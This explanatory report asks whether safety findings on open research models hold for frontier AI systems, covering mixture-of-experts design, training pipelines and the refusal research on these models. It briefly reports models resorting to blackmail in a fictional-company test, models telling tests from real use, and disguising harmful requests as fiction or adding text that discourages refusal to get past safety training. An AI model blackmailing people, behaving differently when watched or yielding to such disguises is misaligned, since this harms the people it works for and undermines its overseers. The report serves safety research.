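# Do safety findings on open research models hold for frontier AI systems? Differences in architecture and training

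## How research models and frontier systems are built

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they encode what the model has learned. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models, train them further and examine how they work. Other developers sell access to their models but keep the weights private. Much of AI safety research needs the weights, since a researcher can hardly trace a refusal to particular computations with only chat access. The field therefore does much of its work on open models, many of which are smaller and simpler in design than the systems the public uses. Whether a finding holds for those systems depends on the finding and on which differences between the models affect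 it.

In this report, a research model is an open-weight model that researchers outside the leading laboratories can run, fine-tune and inspect. A frontier system is one of the most capable deployed models of its time, together with its full training pipeline and tools. A finding transfers when its direction, size or both hold on another model.

Some models have features of both research models and frontier systems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has open weights and a long, many-stage training pipeline. The company estimates that the model is about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. Few outsiders could afford to retrain it, but its technical report is a rare public account of how a system near the frontier is built. Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is fully a research model. In *Olmo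 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the weights, the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. These two models are the main examples below.

### The network

Research models and frontier systems are both transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention step that gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward block that then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole of every feed-forward block, so the model uses all its parameters for each token. The Olmo 3 models are dense and come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

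In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model the layer holds many feed-forward blocks side by side, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The output of the layer is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts i,

where x is the vector that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives to that expert. Many designs add a shared expert that every token passes through.

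Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, shows how sparse a mixture-of-experts model can be. Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion, or just under 5%. Each layer has one shared expert and 128 others, of which the router picks four, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Those four are only 3.1% of the 128, but the active share of all parameters is higher because the attention steps and the shared expert process every token. If all layers follow the same pattern, the always-active parameters plus 128 experts total 1,050 billion, and the always-active parameters plus four experts total 52 billion. Solving these two equations gives roughly 8 billion parameters per expert, summed over all layers, and 20 billion that are always active.

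DeepSeek-V4-Pro is even sparser, with 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active, or 3%. Its router selects six of 384 experts. In the first three layers, a fixed function of the token's identity, rather than a learned router, assigns the experts regardless of the surrounding text. Smaller models can be sparse too. Mistral's Small 4 has 128 experts and 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. A research model today may well be an MoE model, though the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is not.

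The context window is the number of tokens a model can process at once, including its own output. Olmo 3 supports about 65,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 support a million. The computation required for ordinary attention grows with the square of the length, and developers reduce it in different ways. In three out of four layers of Olmo 3, each token can attend only to tokens within a 4,096-token window. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses the stored entries for earlier tokens. Some of its layers merge every four entries into one and let each token attend to 1,024 of the merged entries. Other layers merge every 128 entries into one and let each token attend to all the merged entries, about 7,800 at a million tokens. Only the most recent 128 tokens stay uncompressed. Later tokens in a very long conversation therefore receive an instruction from the start in compressed form, and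 a method that traces attention from token to token in Olmo 3 would need reworking for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A natively multimodal model is a single network that learns from images or sound as well as text during its main training, so it does not need a separate tool to caption pictures. Mistral Large 4 has a vision encoder of 1.6 billion parameters, which converts images into vectors the rest of the model can use. The Olmo 3 models process only text.

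### From raw text to a finished model

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. The model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion, six times as many. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training Olmo 3 32B from start to finish took 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at rental prices. The gap in cost is about a hundredfold, although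 the Olmo figure leaves out the research that came before the final run.

In midtraining, developers continue training the model on a smaller, selected set of documents. Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the 32B model then received another 100 billion that included long documents, to extend its context window. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix. A "base" model trained this way has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, which matters to researchers who treat it as a blank starting point. DeepSeek-AI counts context extension as part of pretraining and lengthens the training sequences in steps from 4,000 tokens to a million.

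Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example outputs. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, the examples contain long written reasoning before each answer. DeepSeek-AI starts to diverge from the simple recipe at this stage. It fine-tunes copies of the same base model separately to produce specialists in mathematics, coding, agent work, instruction following and other domains.

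Outside researchers who fine-tune a finished model often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes fewer computing resources than training every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, this reduces the trainable numbers from about 16.8 million to about 131,000. LoRA can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but it is a different process from a developer's training, which updates every weight.

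Preference training teaches a model which of several acceptable answers people prefer. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of answer pairs. DPO raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. An older approach trains a separate reward model on human judgments and uses its scores for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI has dropped the separate reward model. For tasks that no program can check, the model itself judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and write better at the same time, so the judge changes during training, unlike Olmo's fixed pairs.

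Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. In GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI uses, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer counts for as much as its reward r stands above or below the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely. This can move the model far from its starting point, so many recipes subtract a KL penalty. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. A larger coefficient keeps the model closer to its starting point. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through midtraining, SFT,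 DPO and two rounds of RLVR, set the coefficient at 0.01.

Agentic reinforcement learning puts the model in an environment, such as a computer terminal, where it uses tools over many steps, and grades it on the outcome. Olmo 3 Instruct learns to call tools partly from examples in its fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-AI trains a specialist for agent work and runs a purpose-built system of sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can act without affecting anything outside. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the company spent three weeks on reinforcement learning between the preview of 6 October 2026 and the final version, and that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. If the reinforcement learning accounts for most of that gain, three weeks were enough to change how the model acts with tools, with no change to its architecture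 or pretraining.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It is best known as a way to make a small model resemble a large one, and it can take very little data. Bengio and colleagues mention highly capable models that developers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Distillation can also improve ability substantially. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Ettinger and colleagues measured 15.7% for Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, and 70.3% for a Qwen model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

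At DeepSeek-AI, distillation is also how the flagship gets its final form. The company merges its specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which minimises

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ), summed over the specialists i.

π_θ is the model in training (the student), π_Eᵢ is specialist i (one of the teachers), and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. The student generates its own text, and at each point training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teachers'. The previous generation used a joint round of reinforcement learning for this step, which distillation has now replaced entirely. Because the model users interact with is a student of several heavily trained specialists, an experiment that applies RLVR directly to one model is closer to how a specialist is trained than to how the final product is.

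### How much of the training is reinforcement learning

Research models once received only light reinforcement learning. According to published figures, they now receive more, so the common description of them as lightly trained is less accurate than it was.

Training computation is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, or about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for 21 days on 224 chips. This extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 12% of the main pretraining run, and gave an open research model with 32 billion parameters about three-quarters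 as much reinforcement learning as R1 had in total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to create a family of models, counts more broadly and reports 1.4 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 17% of all computation excluding offline data generation.

Reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours overstates its share of the computation, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses less of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak capacity and reinforcement learning 5–20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1's 5% of GPU-hours would be under 3% of the arithmetic operations.

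No comparable figures are at hand for the closed laboratories, and the published claims vary in quality. SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If so, the balance at OpenAI shifted far towards post-training, but this is an outside firm's account. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, relays a disclosure from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, that its Composer 1.5 model used more computation in reinforcement learning than its base model used in pretraining. That would put the share above one half, but the report is second-hand and concerns a specialised coding model. The research group Epoch AI describes the data on the scaling of reinforcement learning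 as thin in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the share of computation spent on reinforcement learning will grow with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of dividing fixed amounts of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. With little pretraining, the model was too weak to benefit from rewards, but once it was good enough, further pretraining helped less and less. Whether the same percentages hold for models a thousand or more times larger is an open question, and safety researchers face the same kind of question about their own findings.

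Bengio and colleagues note that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers know little about how most of the advanced models are developed and safeguarded, and least about systems that companies use only internally. So when a claim gives a closed model's number of experts or amount of reinforcement learning, it matters whether the developer disclosed the figure in a technical report or someone else inferred it from prices, speed or leaked remarks. Such an estimate is still an inference even when many people repeat it.

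### Four kinds of finding

Safety papers make claims of different kinds, and each kind can fail to transfer for its own reason.

One clear case of a model deceiving its user or exploiting its grader after some training proves that the behaviour can happen. Another model may still not show it, because it lacks an ability the behaviour needs or because its developer has trained against it. Not finding a behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than finding it, since a small model that never schemes in a test may be unable to scheme. Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary skills when they tried to use experiments on small models to choose training data. Small models score no better than chance on some tasks, for example in mathematics and code, so the team switched to a finer measure based on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Few safety tests have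 a finer measure of this kind.

Many papers report a rate, such as the share of conversations in which a model lies. That rate depends on the setting as well as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has three modes of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek-AI trained with different length penalties and context windows, so a single set of weights could have three rates of the same behaviour. The rate also depends on the length of the task. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving at each step, and the steps are independent, it misbehaves at least once in 63% of 1,000-step tasks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), compared with 0.1% of one-step chats. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model's rate in a test may differ from its rate in deployment.

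Claims about a model's internal mechanisms, such as the claim that one direction in its internal vectors governs refusal, are the most exposed to changes in architecture. In an ordinary transformer, all layers read from and write to a single running vector per token, called the residual stream, and much interpretability work looks for meaningful directions in it. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four such vectors per token and mixes them from layer to layer in proportions that depend on the input, so a tool that reads the residual stream at the twentieth layer of Olmo 3 has no exact counterpart there. MoE layers add another difficulty because an expert that the router skips for one token contributes nothing to that token, even if it seemed important for another. The two models might refuse the same requests at the same rate through different mechanisms.

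Developers most want to use claims that an intervention, such as a set of documents, a penalty or a fine-tuning run, makes a model behave better. The usual obstacles to applying these claims to frontier systems are differences in the size of the intervention and in the training that follows it. When a researcher fine-tunes a finished research model, no further training follows, whereas a laboratory that adds the same documents during midtraining continues to train the model. In a pipeline like DeepSeek's, the effect would have to survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in each specialist model, and then the merging of the specialists. Later training could erode or strengthen the effect, depending partly on the training settings. For example, a strong KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference copy, which helps preserve whatever effect the intervention had on that copy.

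### One comparison, many differences

Suppose a researcher finds some bad behaviour in 30% of trials with Olmo 3 32B and in 5% of trials with a closed frontier system. The models differ in size, sparsity, attention, training data, preference training, reinforcement learning and perhaps distillation, and the 25-point gap reflects the combined effects of these differences, including their interactions. A single comparison cannot separate these effects, so it does not show that larger models are safer or that the finding was an artefact of weak training. Equal rates would be just as hard to interpret, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

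Closed systems also include components outside the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. Such systems may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. If the 5% was measured on a product with a filter, the underlying model might misbehave as often as Olmo 3 does.

Comparisons between related models are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a smaller sibling, Flash, with 284 billion parameters and largely the same training setup, so size is the main difference between them. Size affects some benchmark scores much more than others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the Flash base model scores 88.7% and the Pro base model 90.1%. On Simple-QA verified, which asks for facts without offering choices, Flash scores 30.1% and Pro 55.2%. Size may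 well affect safety properties just as unevenly, and a property that is stable between two sizes may still change at the next. Checkpoints from successive stages of one training pipeline, such as Olmo 3's, allow a similar comparison in which the architecture is fixed and only the training differs.

The cleanest experimental design is to train the same model twice and change one thing. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* did this with a one-billion-parameter model, putting the treated version and the control through post-training with identical settings. Any systematic difference between two such models comes from the one change. But each comparison requires a second training run, which a university can afford for a model with one billion parameters but hardly anyone can for one with a trillion. The experiments with the fewest confounders therefore tend to use the models furthest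 from the frontier.

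## Which models safety research uses

In one count of 330 AI safety studies whose model access could be established, about nine in ten used an open-weight model. Most of those also used closed models, and only a quarter relied on open weights alone.

The count comes from one researcher's 2026 analysis, published as a blog post, of 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. The researcher collected the works from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the works from 1 to 4 according to how much their central results depended on frontier models. It based each score on the work's text, its publication date, the models it used and a note of the strongest model available at the time. It scored 477 works, and the other 44 had too little information to score.

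| Score | What the central result needed | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models (a proof, for example) | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models below the frontier were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but the main result also appeared below the frontier | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | Frontier capability or access was necessary | 13 | 2.7% |

Overall, 64.4% of the works needed no frontier model (a score of 1 or 2). Among the quarter with the most citations per year, 44.8% needed no frontier model and 7.3% depended on one. Among papers affiliated with at least one frontier laboratory, 47.3% needed no frontier model.

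The scores are rough. The researcher checked ten by hand and agreed with the AI model on five. The other five differed by one level, and the AI model's score was higher in four of them. The researcher also had 100 works scored again under two sets of instructions, one favouring high scores and the other favouring low ones. The share with a score of 4 stayed between 0 and 5%, while the share with a score of 1 or 2 moved between 53% and 65%. The finding that few published works depend on a frontier model therefore seems reliable, but the distinction between scores of 2 and 3 is unclear. The sample excludes unpublished research inside the laboratories, where one would expect to find most of the work that needs a frontier model.

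### What the scores do not measure

The scale measures whether someone could obtain a result with models below the frontier, not whether the result also holds at the frontier. One defence against adversarial attacks, for example, scored 2 because its developers demonstrated it on Llama 2 7B Chat and two other models well below the frontier. It would have the same score whether or not it works on a model trained like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If anything, transfer to the frontier is most in doubt for the 52% of works that scored 2, since their main results did not need stronger models.

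Works with a score of 3 can provide some evidence about transfer. In one of them, researchers placed models in a fictional company where they could resort to blackmail. DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. The researchers also tested closed models that were then at the frontier, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The comparison was not exact, because o3 misunderstood the original set-up and the researchers had to adapt it.

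Scores differ considerably between fields within AI safety. Of 104 interpretability papers, 86.5% scored 1 or 2. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% of papers scored 3, which makes sense because the field studies what the strongest models do. Control and monitoring had the highest share of frontier-dependent work, at 8.9%. Researchers in this field design ways to supervise a model that may be working against them, and such methods are hard to test on a model too weak to subvert anything. Interpretability researchers can usually get a result from a modest model, but the result may not hold for a different architecture.

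Of the 330 studies, 64.2% mixed open and closed models, 25.8% used only open weights, 8.2% used only closed models through a developer's interface, and 1.8% used only a laboratory's internal models. Among 93 highly cited studies, the open-only share was half as large, at 12.9%, and the mixed share was higher, at 72.0%. The highly cited studies therefore stand out more for testing a wider range of models than for working on closed ones. However, the mixed category includes both studies that run the same experiment on open and closed models and studies that experiment on an open model and use a closed one to grade the answers. Only the first kind provides evidence on whether findings transfer between open and closed models.

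### Applied research tests closed models, but old ones

Outside AI safety, researchers mostly test closed models, and the models are often out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (*Frontier Lag*, 2026) searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. About a third of these, 6,108, are in medicine. The rest cover law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a large group of other subjects. The corpus is useful for comparison, but it is not a sample of safety research.

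For each paper they calculated

gap = (index score of the best model available when the tests took place) − (index score of the strongest model the paper tested).

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 set at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by 4.07 points a year.

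The direction of this finding is much more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date for their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication for the rest. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a full year. It was 3.52 points for the 746 papers that stated a usable date, but those papers are not a random sample, since medical papers stated the date far more often than coding papers. Of all the papers with a calculable gap, 17.2% tested the best model available at the time.

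Four model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) account for 86.7% of the papers whose main model could be identified. Of these, only Llama is open-weight. In late 2025 and early 2026, the most common main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024. A study can therefore be well behind the frontier even if it uses a closed model. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest publication delays, cost and limited access as possible reasons, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

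Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. These abstracts assume that the findings transfer to other models without testing whether they do. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments on newer models, so the conclusions may still be right. Checking them would often be difficult, because among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts say whether the mode was on.

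### Stronger open models, and the ones researchers chose

Safety researchers who need weights can now get much stronger models than Llama 2. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap has widened a little. By this measure the best open models are closer to the frontier than the models in the median applied paper, although the two figures cover different periods.

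Many of the strongest open models are large mixture-of-experts models trained to reason. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, from July 2025, has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, and scores 145.8 on the index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, about level with GPT-5. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

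The four-month figure may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Another 2026 blog post measured how long after a closed model an open one first reached the same score on 17 benchmarks. The delay was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. Part of the difference could arise because some companies that host open models run them with subtly degraded performance.

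It is less clear whether safety researchers use these large models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with six dense models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had made by distilling R1 into Qwen and Llama models. According to the announcement quoted in *On DeepSeek's r1*, it did so to support the research community. A commenter on Greenblatt's June 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, had the impression that safety researchers had "barely used" the weights of R1 or DeepSeek-V3 and worked instead with the 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and with QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Someone replied that people did use the 70-billion-parameter Llama and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger models.

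This is one person's impression from mid-2025 or later, though the commentator reports looking again for counterexamples and finding few. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They write that R1's release enabled independent safety research on near-frontier models, and cite two works from 2025 as examples. The two accounts could both be true if a few groups studied R1 itself and many more studied the smaller models distilled from it. The choice of model matters because a distilled 8-billion-parameter model imitates R1's answers but keeps the dense architecture of the Llama model it started from. Neither the commentator's impression nor the dataset of 521 works covers 2026, when the strongest of these open models appeared, so researchers' use of them may have grown since.

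### Memory, training cost and tools

Researchers may not have the hardware to run or train a model that they can freely download. The first obstacle is memory, because a model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. In a common format, each parameter takes two bytes, so running the model requires at least that much memory per parameter. Training every weight takes far more. A standard method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold the weight itself, its gradient (the direction in which to change it), a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages that steady the updates. The table uses these two figures to show how many chips with 80 GB of memory each task would take for four models.

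| Model | Parameters (active) | Memory to run | Chips to run | Memory to train fully | Chips to train fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8B dense model | 8 billion (all) | 16 GB | 1 | 128 GB | 2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion (all) | 64 GB | 1 | 512 GB | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion (22 billion) | 470 GB | 6 | 3.8 TB | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 3.2 TB | 40 | 25.6 TB | 320 |

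These are lower bounds, since they leave out the working memory for the text being processed. Sparsity does not reduce them, because the next token may need different experts and so every expert has to be available. Storing each parameter in one byte or half a byte would reduce the 40 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 20 or 10. This lower precision slightly changes the numbers inside the model, which matters more to researchers studying those numbers than to people reading the model's answers.

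LoRA removes most of the extra memory that training takes, but the researcher still has to load the frozen weights. That again takes at least 40 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while one chip may be just enough for Olmo 3 32B.

Sparsity reduces the computation needed for training. The arithmetic for each token grows with the active parameters, so training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a given text should take only about 1.5 times as much computation as training Olmo 3 32B. But the researcher needs 320 connected chips at once, and a small fine-tuning job leaves many of them idle while others finish. The budget for Olmo 3 implies a price of about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, 320 chips cost $640 an hour, compared with $14 for the seven needed for Olmo 3 32B, and the researcher also pays for time spent debugging. A controlled experiment that compares two versions, with five random starting points for each,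 requires paying for ten runs.

Tests of behaviour largely avoid these costs. Hosting companies run large open models and charge by the token, so a researcher can measure how often Kimi K2.6 refuses a request without owning any chips. These companies rarely provide access to the model's internal activations, and a researcher who wants to retrain the model has to find a service that supports it. The costs therefore fall most heavily on interpretability and on experiments that change the training, while evaluations can use models closer to the frontier. The scores in the dataset of 521 works fit this pattern, although differences between the fields' research questions could also produce it.

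The remaining obstacle is a lack of tools. Much interpretability software is written for dense transformers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not one. Some tools also have to be rebuilt for each model. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into features a person can try to interpret, and one trained on Llama's activations can't be used directly on Kimi's. Working code, trained autoencoders and earlier results for comparison already exist for familiar 8-billion-parameter models, but a researcher who picks a new trillion-parameter model may spend months producing them before starting the safety experiment.

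## Mixture-of-experts models: do refusals and safety training carry over?

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, training on a safety example updates only the experts that the router picks for its tokens. If the router sends a harmful request to other experts, those experts may have had less safety training.

### A layer with eight experts

Take a layer with eight experts, of which the router picks two for each token. Suppose the safety examples are plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and that the router usually picks experts 2 and 5 at the point where the answer begins. The layer's output there is

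y = g₂(x) · E₂(x) + g₅(x) · E₅(x).

The other six experts do not appear in the formula, so their gradient is zero and training on this token does not change them. After many examples, experts 2 and 5 push the model firmly towards refusing. Then a user presents the same request as a scene in a novel. This changes the vector x, so the router picks experts 3 and 7, which do not push the model towards refusing.

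Safety training is unlikely to miss any expert altogether. If routing were random, the chance that a given expert in a layer that picks two of eight received none of the tokens in a 50-token prompt would be 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. In a layer that picks six of 384, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's do, the chance would be 46% for one prompt but negligible over a thousand. Attention weights and shared experts also learn from every example. But real routing is not random, and work on dense models suggests that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An expert could process thousands of tokens from safety examples but hardly any of those that determine whether the model refuses or helps.

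Training also changes the router, which creates a second problem. Suppose the developer adds the disguised request to the training data with a refusal as the target. Training can teach experts 3 and 7 to refuse, or it can change the router so that this request goes to experts 2 and 5. The model's answers on the training data are the same either way. In the second case, experts 3 and 7 still haven't learned to refuse, and the router may send them a request with a different disguise.

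There is little evidence that safety training fails in MoE models when harmful requests are plainly worded. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested eight open MoE models as released. The models gave unsafe answers to 0–7% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. But in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model from Alibaba, responded harmlessly to only 4–9% of requests under three kinds of disguise. Dense models are also vulnerable to disguised requests, so this result alone does not show that routing is the cause.

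### Where refusal sits

Several research groups have claimed that MoE models contain "safety experts". The claim rests on counting. A researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and computes, for each expert e,

d(e) = (how often the router picks e on harmful prompts) − (how often it picks e on harmless prompts).

Most experts score near zero and a few score high. Kim and colleagues build on earlier studies, which concluded that a model's safety depends heavily on the high-scoring experts. If so, a developer could monitor or protect a few dozen experts instead of the whole network.

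*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) examines this claim in three open models with quite different routers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B picks four of 32 experts in each layer, Mixtral 8x7B picks two of eight, and OLMoE, from the Allen Institute for AI, picks eight of 64.

Marbut and colleagues first looked for a refusal signal known from dense models. In those models, the average residual-stream vector for harmful prompts differs from the average for harmless prompts in a consistent direction, and refusal depends on that direction. They found such a direction in all three MoE models, and behavioural tests confirmed that the models' refusals depended on it. A claim about internal mechanisms thus held across a large change in architecture, though all three models, unlike DeepSeek-V4, still have an ordinary residual stream.

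The outputs of individual experts contained much of the refusal signal, but not all of it, and the expert with the strongest signal was often not in the layer where the overall signal was strongest. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included safety rules, more of the signal seemed to lie outside the experts. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals that follow from the instructions, while the experts hold what the model learned in training, but they did not test attention separately.

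Routing frequencies mostly did not predict which experts mattered for refusal. Across nine combinations of model and system prompt, the rank correlation between d(e) and a measure of an expert's effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Experts chosen for a large difference in routing frequency affected refusal more than randomly chosen ones in GPT-OSS, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE.

Part of this comes from how the experts were counted. Marbut and colleagues first counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, and the differences in GPT-OSS and OLMoE seemed to be concentrated in a few experts. But the router in GPT-OSS picks four experts, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Together the four hold 15% of the routing probability, slightly more than the 12.5% they would hold if it were spread evenly over all 32 experts. When the count included every chosen expert,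 the entropy of the differences, which is low when a few experts account for most of them, rose from about 1.5 to 2.0 in GPT-OSS and from 2.1 to 3.0 in OLMoE. In Mixtral it was about 3.2 under both counts, so the differences were spread out either way. Counting more experts per token probably spreads the differences somewhat by itself, but the wider count is more meaningful because all the chosen experts contribute to the output.

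*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that the 174 most-used of Mixtral's 256 experts accounted for 80% of the routing on harmful prompts, compared with the 176 most-used on harmless ones. This was a course project with ten prompts of each kind, so it adds only a little evidence.

Studies that count how often each expert is used may have mostly found experts that respond to harmful content, while other experts produce the refusal. Marbut and colleagues suggest this possibility, drawing on an earlier study that proposed the two groups. For now, a list of safety experts made by counting is weak evidence about where a model's refusals come from.

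### Running fewer experts to save time

A token's route through an MoE model can change without retraining. Companies that run these models can speed them up by using fewer experts per token than the developer intended, and they usually check only that accuracy holds. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) also checked refusals in *SafeStart*. They ran nine MoE models with about two-thirds of the usual number of experts and gave each model 472 harmful requests, with and without added text that discouraged refusal.

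With one such text, the share of harmful answers rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by less than two points. Human annotators, who did not know which version wrote each answer, measured a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE. The other six models showed no significant rise, and two of them, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B, became safer.

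How models weight their experts may explain part of the difference. Some models rescale the weights of the chosen experts so that they always add up to the same total. Others do not, so removing an expert also shrinks the layer's output. All three affected models lack rescaling, but so do two models that showed no significant rise, and nine models are too few to confirm the explanation.

Potraghloo and colleagues also found that most of the damage arose while the model was reading the prompt and writing its first few tokens, which agrees with the work on dense models about where safety training has its effect. Their remedy uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and the reduced number after that. On 889 new requests, using fewer experts throughout raised harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 points in the three affected models, compared with 0.6 to 2.6 points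 with the remedy. A refusal rate measured through one hosting company may therefore not hold for the same weights at another.

### Training experts and router in turn

If ordinary safety training can succeed by rerouting requests, a developer may want to stop it from doing so. Liang and colleagues designed a method for this called RASA. It needs pairs of requests with the same harmful aim, one plain and refused, the other disguised and answered. For each expert it computes

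Δ(e) = P(e is active | disguised request) − P(e is active | plain request).

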